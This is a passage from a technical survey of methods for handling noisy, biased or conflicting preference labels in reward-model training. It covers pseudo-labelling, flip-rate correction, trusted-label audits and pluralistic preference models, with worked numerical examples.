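This memory seems to matter a great deal. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-8B on five benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 72.5 |
| Majority vote over current verdicts | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without memory | 70.4 |

Without the memory, training left the model slightly worse than before. But the memory also makes the first pseudo-label very hard to change. After one pseudo-label, the memory is +1 or −1, and even eight verdicts the other way can only bring the total to zero, so the label can't switch sides until at least one round has gone unanimously against it. The memory therefore prevents drift partly by tying the labels to the model's early judgements, including its mistakes.

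Measured against human labels, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels still rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. Removing the wrong pseudo-labels changed the final result only from 73.5 to 73.3. The training still relied partly on human labels, because Liang and colleagues had used them beforehand to drop every pair that the model already judged correctly in all eight attempts.

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPO, a method that combines a few human preference pairs with many single answers that nobody has compared. SSPO estimates the score that best separates chosen from rejected answers in the pairs, then labels each single answer good or bad depending on whether it scores above or below that threshold.

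Scores shift during training, so a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. SSPO updates its threshold on every batch, using a running average in which the new value has a weight of only 5%. It also starts with all the weight on the human pairs and gradually moves it to the pseudo-labels. Mistral-7B trained with SSPO on 611 pairs and 20,786 single answers reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7%, compared with 18.2% for the best rival. The gradual shift contributed little, since giving both kinds of data equal weight throughout still achieved 26.0%.

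Lee and colleagues also swapped some labels in a toy task where a small model had to learn to prefer short words. With 50 pairs and 30% swapped, SSPO was 73.9% accurate and DPO 66.5%. With ten pairs and half swapped, SSPO still reached 75.7%. Labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about which word is better, so that result must come from something else, such as luck with so few pairs or the choice of training settings.

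SSPO depends on its human pairs being right on average. If they favour long answers, the threshold will pass that preference on to thousands of answers that no annotator has compared.

### A bias in both the labels and the starting model

If only the starting model or only the annotators have a bias, the labels and the model's predictions will repeatedly disagree on the same type of pair. For example, if the model favours agreeable answers and the annotators don't, the model will often prefer the more agreeable answer when the annotators chose the other one. If the annotators have the bias instead, the disagreements will be in the opposite direction. In either case, a developer can look for such clusters and check them before correcting anything.

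Some biases are also detectable without labels. A judge that prefers a different answer when the two answers swap places must be wrong at least once. Liang and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders, and ConsistRM raised this score from 59.9% to 65.2% for Qwen3-4B, averaged over two benchmarks. Biases toward length and agreeableness are harder to isolate, because changing either one usually changes the answer's content too.

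Suppose, as before, that 75% of annotators choose the agreeable answer over a better, honest one, and that the starting model also gives the agreeable answer a probability of 75%. With η = 0.8, the wrong labels get a posterior weight of 0.92 and the correct ones 0.57. Training then moves the model's probability for the agreeable answer from 75% to 92%. Using a warm-up or a model trained on other parts of the data wouldn't change these numbers, because both would learn the same 75% preference. The labels would also look consistent in the embedding, and the verdicts would be stable over time. All these measurements would be the same if the agreeable answer really were better.

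## How much does a small set of trusted labels help?

Suppose again that the annotators and the starting model both favour the agreeable answer 75% of the time, although the honest one is always better. A developer picks ten of these pairs at random and asks specialists to check the facts in both answers. The specialists choose the honest answer all ten times. If the agreeable answer were better in 75% of such pairs, this would happen in about one in a million samples of ten pairs (0.25¹⁰).

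Trusted labels are labels that somebody has checked carefully enough to treat as correct. They break the self-confirming loop because the checkers don't use the model's scores, so comparing those scores with the trusted labels measures the model's errors even when it is confident. This only works if the checkers don't share the original annotators' bias towards agreeable answers. Ten more hurried votes from those annotators would mostly favour the agreeable answer again.

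### Estimating flip rates from clean labels

*CleanRM*, which Pan and colleagues released in October 2026, uses a few trusted labels to estimate flip rates that vary from answer to answer. It works on single answers that somebody has labelled good or bad, and it gives each answer two flip rates. The first, μ, is the probability that a good answer gets the label "bad", and the other, ν, is the probability that a bad answer gets the label "good". Training has two stages:

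1. A small network predicts μ and ν for every noisily labelled answer. The method uses them to convert each recorded label r (1 for good, 0 for bad) into an estimated true label, (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν). It then uses optimal transport to match these estimates to the trusted labels, where the cost of a match depends on how far apart the two labels are and how different the two answers' embeddings are. The network adjusts μ and ν to lower the total cost, so that similar answers end up with similar labels.
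2. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with a loss that corrects for the predicted rates.

With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, a "good" label becomes 1.5 and a "bad" label becomes −0.17. These values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but they average to the true label. A good answer is labeled "good" 70% of the time, so its average is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1. A bad answer's average is 0.

The loss follows the same logic. For an answer with the label "good", it is

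corrected loss = [(1 − ν) × (loss if good) − μ × (loss if bad)] / (1 − μ − ν)

and for the label "bad", the two rates and the two losses swap places. In the example, a "good" label counts as 1.5 times the loss for good minus 0.5 times the loss for bad. Averaged over the label errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. This is rDPO's correction with separate flip rates for each answer.

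Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if the flip rates μ and ν are right. If they are wrong, the formula can magnify the error because it divides by 1 − μ − ν. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 0.4, one "good" label counts as six times the loss for good minus five times the loss for bad.

The team tested the method on three datasets. They turned the graded scores into good and bad labels, kept 5% of the training labels clean, and flipped some of the rest at rates that varied by answer. The table shows R² on clean test labels.

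| Method | Clean labels used? | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | no | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| MW-Net | yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| TrainRef | yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than giving every answer the average label. TrainRef was the best of the eight older methods that use clean labels. SelectiveRM uses no clean labels and instead leaves out labels that don't fit the predictions for similar answers, yet it beat seven of those eight on HelpSteer. So trusted labels help less than one might expect if the method uses them badly.

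Most of CleanRM's advantage comes from letting the flip rate vary between answers. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.100 with one flip rate for all answers and 0.232 with varying rates but forward correction in place of the corrected loss. The correction still helped with a larger language model of 70 billion parameters, where CleanRM raised R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.673 to 0.808.

The reward models also trained chat models, which Pan and colleagues scored on three safety tests, where higher is safer.

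| Reward model's training | Qwen3-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN | Llama-3.1-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.661 | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| TrainRef | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

Few trusted labels were needed on UltraFeedback, where R² levelled off with about 60% of the clean set (about 3% of the training data).

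The researchers simulated all of this noise, though, and used the datasets' original labels as the "clean" ones. A language model wrote UltraFeedback's scores, so any bias it has toward long answers is in both the trusted 5% and the test set. The experiment shows that CleanRM can undo flips the researchers added, but not that it would remove a bias already in the original labels.

Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work, but the two rates could be useful there. Suppose a developer always lists the longer answer first. One rate would then be the chance that annotators reject the longer answer when it is better, say 5%, and the other the chance that they reject the shorter answer when it is better, say 60%. When the model scores both answers equally, a vote for the shorter answer would produce a gradient about 3.4 times as large under the corrected loss as a vote for the longer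 one. FA-DPO can't represent this bias because its flip rates are symmetric.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Another approach starts with pseudo-labels from an AI judge, or teacher, on a large number of pairs, and human labels on a small random sample of them. It adds a correction to the loss:

loss = (average loss on the pseudo-labels, over all pairs) + (average over the human-labelled pairs of: loss on the human label − loss on the pseudo-label)

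Suppose the teacher picks the agreeable answer on 75% of pairs and careful human checkers pick it on 10%. If the reward model gives the agreeable answer probability p, the teacher's pseudo-labels push its margin up with strength 0.75 − p. The correction adds (0.10 − p) − (0.75 − p), which is −0.65 for any p. The total push is 0.10 − p, so the model settles at 10%.

The correction works however inaccurate the teacher is, as long as the human-labelled pairs are a random sample. The average pseudo-label loss on the sample then has the same expected value as the average over all pairs, so the two cancel in expectation and leave only the loss on the human labels. If a developer collected human labels only on easy pairs, the correction would measure the teacher's errors on those pairs and apply them to all pairs.

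But the correction is noisy when there are few human labels. In the example, 100 human labels alone would estimate the 10% with a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. Adding the teacher's labels raises the standard error to 5.3 points if its choices are unrelated to the humans' from pair to pair, because the difference between two unrelated labels varies more than either label does. The teacher helps when it usually makes the same choice as the human. If both picked the first answer half the time and agreed on 95% of pairs, the standard error would fall from 5.0 points with human labels alone to about 2.2 with the teacher.

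#### DeDPO

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply this loss to models that generate images from text. They rewrite it as ordinary training on changed targets. A pair without a human label keeps its pseudo-label. A pair with one gets

target = pseudo-label + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − pseudo-label)

If people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. When the teacher's label is 1 and the human's is 0, the target is 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3, so the correction also makes up for three similar pairs that nobody checked. The multiplier applies to human mistakes too. At 5% coverage, one careless label counts twenty times, which is a good reason to spend longer on each trusted label.

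Pham and colleagues also warn that the correction disappears if the teacher has trained on the human-labelled pairs. The teacher will then agree with the human labels on those pairs, so the differences will be close to zero and its errors on other pairs will go uncorrected.

In the main experiment, humans labelled 1,250 pairs of images and a vision-language model labelled another 3,750. The table gives each trained model's PickScore, a score from a separate model of human taste in images.

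| Training data | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| Human and AI labels, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| Human and AI labels, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 |

DeDPO did about as well as training on four times as many human labels, though the differences are small. It was also more stable as the number of AI labels grew. With about 98,000 AI labels, the score for uncorrected training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell to 21.69, while DeDPO scored 21.89.

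Even when the AI labels came from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time, DeDPO reached 21.90 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, better than with the human labels alone. Labels no better than a coin flip shouldn't help, so part of the gain probably comes from something else, perhaps the larger updates on the human-labelled pairs. On SDXL, CLIP's labels added nothing.

#### ABC-Align

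If the teacher is nearly right, a full correction mostly adds noise. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore put a weight a on the correction, where 1 removes the teacher's bias entirely and 0 leaves it in place. With plenty of pseudo-labels, the best weight is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the teacher's bias, measured as an error in the training gradient, and n is the number of human labels in the batch. S is the variance in the human labels' gradients that the teacher's gradients don't predict. With S = 1 and n = 32, a bias of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.24 and a bias of 0.5 gives 0.89. More human labels also raise the weight, because they make the correction less noisy.

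Nobody knows B in advance, so a controller adjusts a at every training step, along with another weight that affects only the noise. A small batch of human labels will differ from the teacher's by chance, which looks like bias, so the controller splits the batch into two halves and compares one half's disagreement with the other's gradient. Chance differences in separate halves are unrelated, so they cancel on average, while real bias shows up in both.

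The reward-model test used a three-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only its final scoring layer. Human labels covered 5% of the pairs, and four weaker reward models served as teachers. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs. PP-SSL is the older method that always applies the full correction.

| Teacher | Teacher agrees with people | Human labels only | Uncorrected mix | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
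|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

When the teacher is poor, the uncorrected mix does worse than the human labels alone, and ABC-Align avoids this. However, its five-point gain in the bottom row is suspicious, because a teacher at chance provides no information. PP-SSL gained nothing there, as theory would predict. Mixing in meaningless labels shrinks the margins, which may have acted as useful regularisation when human labels were scarce. If so, some of the gain in the other rows has the same cause.

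The controller uses the same weight for every pair, which is risky when a bias is rare. If the teacher is right almost everywhere but favours agreeable answers on 2% of pairs, the overall bias is small and the controller will lower the weight. A batch of 32 human labels would contain such a pair less than half the time. The model then keeps the bias, which follows from the method's criterion of accepting a little bias to reduce noise.

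There is also a limit on how much a teacher can reduce the need for human labels without adding bias. Frankel and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

### Letting trusted pairs set the weights

A developer can also use trusted labels without any model of how errors arise. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) calculate how slightly increasing a training pair's weight would change the trained model's loss on a trusted set. They raise the weights of pairs that would lower this loss, reduce the weights of the rest, and train again. Separate weights for each pair could easily overfit, so they can also compute each weight from a frozen embedding of the pair, which lets them weight new pairs too.

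One study trained a small reward model on 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and used 6,796 trusted comparisons on science, maths and coding to set the weight of each Arena comparison. Loss on a separate test set of the same kind as the trusted data was 15% lower than with equal weights. This is one of the few results here with real annotator errors rather than simulated ones. But the weights also favour pairs on relevant topics, so it's unclear how much of the 15% came from ignoring bad labels. The weights can't fall below zero, so the method can ignore a wrong label but not reverse it.

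*Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 project on collecting preference data, describes finding trusted human-labelled pairs similar to each new pair and putting them as examples in the prompts of several AI annotators. The annotators' votes decide the new pair's label. Each human judgement, including any mistaken one, therefore affects the labels of many pairs.

### Which labels to pay for

If a developer can check only some labels, it matters which ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using models that learn maths by treating their own most common answers as correct. These pseudo-labels grew less accurate during training until performance collapsed. When the researchers excluded the wrong pseudo-labels from training, performance stayed stable.

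Some wrong pseudo-labels do more harm than others. Training rewards each attempt by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the average for that problem. The corrective advantage gap is the distance between the list of rewards under the true answer and the list under the pseudo-label. Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, which becomes the pseudo-label. If two of the other three are right, the gap is 5.3, because training punishes the right attempts as well as rewarding the wrong ones. If none are right, the gap is 2.8. A true label therefore helps most on problems that the model sometimes solves.

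Computing the gap requires the true answer, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts the gap. A small classifier estimates whether each pseudo-label is right, using features such as the spread of answers and the model's internal state. CARE keeps the most reliable pseudo-labels, in proportion to their estimated reliability. A second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining problems. CARE gets true labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest. Both classifiers learn from these true labels. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems for three sizes of Qwen3. All rows except the first and last use true labels for 20% of the training problems.

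| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true labels, largest actual gaps | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

True labels on a random 20% of problems made almost no difference, because the pseudo-labels on the other 80% still made training collapse. Choosing problems by their actual gaps helped the two larger models, but CARE did better even though it could only estimate the gaps. CARE also discarded doubtful pseudo-labels, which the other methods in the table kept. Maths answers are either right or wrong, so the classifiers had exact labels to learn from, whereas checked preference labels would be noisier.

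#### Sending preference pairs to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) is one of two papers from February 2025 that use a reward model to choose which preference pairs people label. It first has a language model label every pair and trains a reward model on the results. It then ranks the pairs by the reward model's margin in favour of the recorded choice. RLTHF automatically reverses the labels at the bottom of the ranking, which the reward model strongly contradicts, and people label the pairs just above them. The cycle then repeats with a new reward model. On HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a set of summary comparisons, this reached about the same accuracy as a fully human-labelled dataset with 6% to 7% of the human labels.

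*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training simulated robots in which a vision-language model labels which of two clips shows better movement. The method keeps labels with a low loss, reverses those with a very high loss, and sends people a random selection of the rest. With 1,000 human labels, it did as well on five tasks as an older method did with 2,000. The same filter barely helped without any human labels. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned from the noisy labels and the filter then amplified its errors.

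Both methods look for errors where the reward model and the label disagree, so they miss biases that the model and the labels share. Labels that are wrong because of a shared bias have large positive margins and rank at the top, where labels are treated as most reliable. RLTHF partly guards against this by first having people check a small sample from the top, less than 0.1% of the pairs. If they often disagree with the labels, the judge's instructions need rewriting. This check would expose a bias that affects most of the top pairs, but it could easily miss one that affects a few per cent. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen pairs from the whole dataset is less efficient at finding ordinary errors, but it gives every kind of pair some chance of being checked.

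### Auditing the labels that a method rejects

A developer who uses RE-PO or a similar method can check directly whether the labels it treats as errors really are errors. Cao and colleagues discuss a few of the pairs whose labels RE-PO rated least reliable, such as the one about the film category, and those labels do look reversed. But because these are extreme cases, they can't show how often RE-PO is wrong about the rest.

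Relabelling a random sample of the labels a method marks as errors can show roughly what share of them were correct. Suppose a method marks 1,000 labels as errors, and trusted checkers relabel a random 100 of those pairs. If 30 of the original labels were correct, the estimated share is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The true share probably lies between 21% and 39%. Relabelling 400 pairs would halve the standard error.

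If 30 per cent of the marked labels are right, reversing all of them would still fix more labels than it broke, about 70 against 30 in each hundred. But if the method gave these labels an average posterior weight of 0.10, only about ten in each hundred should have been right. The method is then overconfident, and the weights on such labels should be closer to 0.3.

The checkers shouldn't see the recorded label or the model's score. People in Wu's experiment seldom noticed swapped choices, so a checker who sees the original label may well go along with it. Mixing in unmarked pairs keeps checkers from guessing that every label is suspect, and shows how many errors the method misses. If 15% of the 9,000 unmarked labels are wrong, that is 1,350 errors, against 700 among the marked ones, so the method has found about a third of all the errors.

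Checkers make mistakes too, which a developer can measure by including pairs with a known answer. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image datasets, corrects the share of labels that a checker calls wrong with the formula

true share wrong = (observed share − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c)

where f_w is the rate at which the checker calls correct labels wrong, and f_c is the rate at which they accept wrong ones. This is the conversion that CleanRM applies to single labels. The checker in that audit never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones, so the uncorrected figure would have been much too low. In the preference example, if both rates are 10%, an observed share of 70% wrong becomes 75%. The standard error grows from 4.6 to 5.7 points. For answers where the checker couldn't decide, *Hard or Mislabeled?* gives two bounds, one counting them all as correct and the other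 as wrong.

#### Looking for a shared trait

The 30 labels that the method wrongly rejected may have something in common. Suppose the annotator preferred the shorter answer in 60 of the 100 marked pairs and the longer one in the other 40. If the method's errors were spread evenly, about 30% of the labels in each group would be correct.

| Annotator preferred | Marked pairs checked | Label was right | Share right |
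|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| Longer answer | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |

The gap is 37.5 points, with a standard error of about 7.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The method is good at catching annotators who were misled by length, but when it rejects a vote for a short answer, it is wrong nearly half the time. The reward model probably favours length, and its corrections reinforce that preference. The developer could stop correcting labels that favour the shorter answer, or give them the 45% weight that the audit supports.

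Comparing the marked and unmarked pairs without relabelling any takes less work, but it provides only a warning sign. If short answers won in 60% of the marked pairs and 40% of the others, the model might be biased towards long answers, or annotators might make more mistakes when they choose short ones. Relabelling is needed to tell which explanation is right. A developer who tests twenty traits should expect about one to look significant by chance, and should confirm any finding on a fresh sample.

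A random sample of 100 records may contain too few examples of a rare trait. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes audits that divide the records into groups beforehand. Its CIFAR-10 audit, on images with several human labels each, uses 40 groups based on the recorded class and how the other two annotators voted. Every group starts with a predicted error rate of 50%, and only the audited records can change that prediction. For preference pairs, the groups could combine which answer was longer, whether the annotators agreed and whether the method marked the label. Keeping the reward model's scores out of the predicted error rates prevents its biases from affecting the audit's results.

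## What if annotators disagree because they want different things?

A checker can confirm or overturn a label only if the pair has a right answer, and every method so far assumes that it does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard preference model also assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. This assumption can fit the data poorly. Huang and colleagues write in a lay summary of RGPO that some tasks are subjective and that people may have different standards, but their method still infers one underlying preference for each pair.

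### What lies behind the disagreements

MultiPref records each person's vote, so researchers can look for the causes of a split. Two annotators with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers judged each pair (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and noted possible causes of the disagreement. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

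| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53, and it's hard to call either choice a mistake. But the differences shown in the table aren't always the reasons people chose as they did. An annotator may pick the shorter answer because they're in a hurry, even if they don't prefer short answers.

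Some annotators may have no preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They attribute 25 of these cases to content that gives nobody a reason for a preference, such as a reply to "Hello" that one person scored at 10, 50 and 100. They attribute another 14 to opinions that people formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. Because the 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, these shares don't apply to PRISM as a whole.

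### What one score does with mixed preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that influences a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, hidden context. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average share of the vote against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between uniformly random pairs from a fixed set of answers.

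Suppose a prompt has a short answer, a detailed one and a rambling one. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them in that order. The other 40 per cent put the detailed answer first, then the rambling one, then the short one.

| Answer | Votes against short | Votes against detailed | Votes against rambling | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
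| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The model scores the detailed answer highest and gives it a 58% chance of beating the short one, although 60% of annotators chose the short one. No annotator made a mistake, but an E-step with η = 0.8 would give the majority's votes on that pair a posterior weight of 0.75 and the minority's 0.84.

The detailed answer may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But it wins only because the rambling answer is in the set, and without that answer the short one would win 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority falsely ranked the rambling answer above the detailed one, the Borda counts would be 60% for the short answer, 50% for the rambling one and 40% for the detailed one, so the majority would get its first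 choice.

Most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, where Borda count is the same as majority vote. The deeper problem is that votes don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to 80% of users by one unit and increases it by twenty units for the other 20%. The average gain is 3.2 units, but 80% of the votes go against mentioning it. Ordinary training gives the answer that mentions the grant a reward 1.39 lower than the answer that doesn't. A method that assumes a 20% flip rate does worse, because it treats every vote for the grant as an error and puts the probability that anyone wants the information at zero.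 Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

### Keeping the vote share

The simplest alternative is to train on the share of annotators who chose each answer. If three out of four chose A, the loss is −0.75 log p − 0.25 log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for A. This equals the average loss over the four votes, so it amounts to training on the individual votes instead of replacing them with a majority or an estimated true label.

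*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares training on vote shares with training on majority labels. On RewardBench, a three-billion-parameter model trained on vote shares from MultiPref was right on 71.7% of pairs, against 75.9% for one trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer3, vote shares did better, at 79.4% against 77.7%. Neither target is clearly better by this measure, which checks only which answer scores higher and so can't show whether a model represents disagreement.

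Vote shares also can't be used to tell whether everybody finds the two answers nearly equal or two groups firmly want opposite things, because a 60–40 split gives a margin of 0.41 in both cases.

### A distribution of scores for each answer

To separate those cases, some reward models give each answer a mean score μ and a spread s, which stands for how much people differ about it. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

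P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a difference in means of 0.5, A wins 76% of the time if both spreads are 0.5 and 57% if both are 2.

Comparisons alone can't determine the means and spreads, because doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that adding two yes-or-no labels per answer is enough to determine them. Suppose 84% of people would put an answer above a "barely acceptable" threshold of 0 and 50% would put it above a "good" threshold of 1. Then its mean and spread must both be 1.

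Adding these labels when training on MultiPref raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, so the gain may partly come from copying their judgement. Such labels are also of little use for measuring how much people differ.

The spread can at least help to find divisive pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured how well models find them, using a score on which 0.5 means chance. On MultiPref, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458, and their mean-and-spread model scored 0.615. Both models predicted annotators' choices with 66% accuracy.

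Siththaranjan and colleagues used the distribution of scores to make a reward model more cautious. They trained on all of HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested how often the model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. An ordinary reward model did so on 25.1% of prompts. Their categorical model, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, did so on 32.1% when they ranked answers by mean score and 13.4% when they ranked them by the 1st percentile of each distribution. The improvement therefore came from the cautious ranking. That ranking helps avoid harmful replies but could hurt minorities, because an answer that 20% of people need and 80% dislike would also have a low 1st percentile.

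### Several reward models

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each kind of preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models so that the share of models that score one answer above another matches the share of annotators who prefer that answer. The method doesn't require records of who cast each vote.

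However, the set may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on every pair among answers A, B and C. Half of them may rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, which makes B the compromise. Or half may rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, which makes A the compromise. Both populations produce the same vote shares, so they can't be distinguished from anonymous pairwise votes, however many are collected.

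With annotator identities, EM can assign people to groups. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, do this for simulated robots, using short clips of movement that each user labels good or bad. Their method, PREC, works as follows:

1. Train a shared network on everyone's clips to predict how the robot's state will change. This step uses no preference labels, so wrong labels can't affect it.
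2. Add several small reward models on top of the shared network, one per group.
3. E-step: for each user, multiply the probabilities that a group's reward model gives to that user's labels, then multiply the result by the group's prior weight, which stays fixed throughout. Assign the user to the group with the highest product.
4. M-step: retrain each group's reward model. Its own members' labels get a weight of 1 and everybody else's a weight of 0.05.
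5. Repeat the E-step and the M-step, eight times in the experiments.

The E-step can assign a user to a reward model with high probability after relatively few labels. If one model gives each of the user's labels a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.6, the user belongs with the first model with 82% probability after ten labels and over 99.9% after fifty.

The small weight in the M-step, which Kim and colleagues call a leak, keeps small groups from overfitting their members' labels, but it also pulls them towards the majority. In a population of 30 where everyone gives the same number of labels, a group of three gets 31% of its training weight from outsiders, while a group of 20 gets about 2%.

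The experiments used 30 scripted users, each with a fixed set of weights on three qualities of movement, such as posture and energy use. PREC's advantage at sorting users grew with the number of groups. Sorting was scored on a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best rival scored 0.62. With five, PREC scored 0.54 and the best rival scored 0.27. The leak raised the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users from 0.364 to 0.481 on one of the four robots, and by 0.01 to 0.03 on the other three.

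Kim and colleagues also varied the number of labels per user on one robot. With 10 to 50 labels each, grouping users did much better overall than training one shared model or a separate model for each user. With 500, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction. MultiPref has about 184 votes per annotator, which falls between these amounts, although thresholds from simulated robots may not carry over to chat. *PEBS* (2026) describes partial pooling, which keeps an estimate for each person but pulls it towards the average.

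These users suit the method unusually well because they all have steady preferences built from the same three qualities. When Kim and colleagues altered 16% or 28% of the labels, the ranking of methods mostly stayed the same, but they leave real human preferences to future work.

### How groups confirm themselves

Grouping annotators also creates a self-confirming loop. The annotators first placed in a group shape its reward model, and that model is then used to choose who joins next.

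Suppose half of all annotators like long answers and half like short ones, and, independently, half like a formal tone and half a casual one. A developer wants to divide them into two groups, each with its own reward model. By chance, 55% of the first group's starting members like long answers, compared with 45% of the second's, while tone preferences are evenly split in both. The first group's reward model then gives a long answer a 55% chance of being preferred to a short one, and the second's gives it 45%. After ten choices between long and short answers, someone who always picked the long one has an 88% probability of belonging to the first group. Assigning people to their most likely group therefore separates everybody by length preference in a single round. Tone has no effect on the assignment because both reward models give formal and casual answers equal chances.

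If the starting groups had differed slightly in tone, the same steps would have sorted people by tone and fitted the labels equally well. A developer who saw only one run might conclude that length is what divides people. Running EM from several starting points and comparing the groups would reveal the problem. Kim and colleagues prove only that each round never lowers the objective, which doesn't rule the problem out. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025), which uses EM to find types of preference for language models, likewise proves convergence only to a stationary point.

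Halpern and colleagues object more fundamentally to fixed groups because preferences depend on context, and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Grouping annotators can also preserve their mistakes. If enough of them prefer agreeable falsehoods to the truth, they may get their own reward model that favours such falsehoods.

### When dissent is an error

There is a strong case for treating disagreement as error when the answer doesn't depend on who is asking, as in arithmetic, or when an annotator clicks the left side every time and so expresses no view. It's also reasonable when a company hires annotators to apply its written guidelines. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls this role "extension" because the annotators extend the designers' own judgement. In this role, even a sincere annotator makes an error by departing from the guidelines.

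Coyne's other two roles are evidence and authority. An annotator who provides evidence can be wrong about the matter being judged, while one with authority helps decide what the system should do and can be outvoted without being mistaken. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and choosing a role for each. For example, a developer could estimate true labels for factual accuracy and keep vote shares for length and tone.

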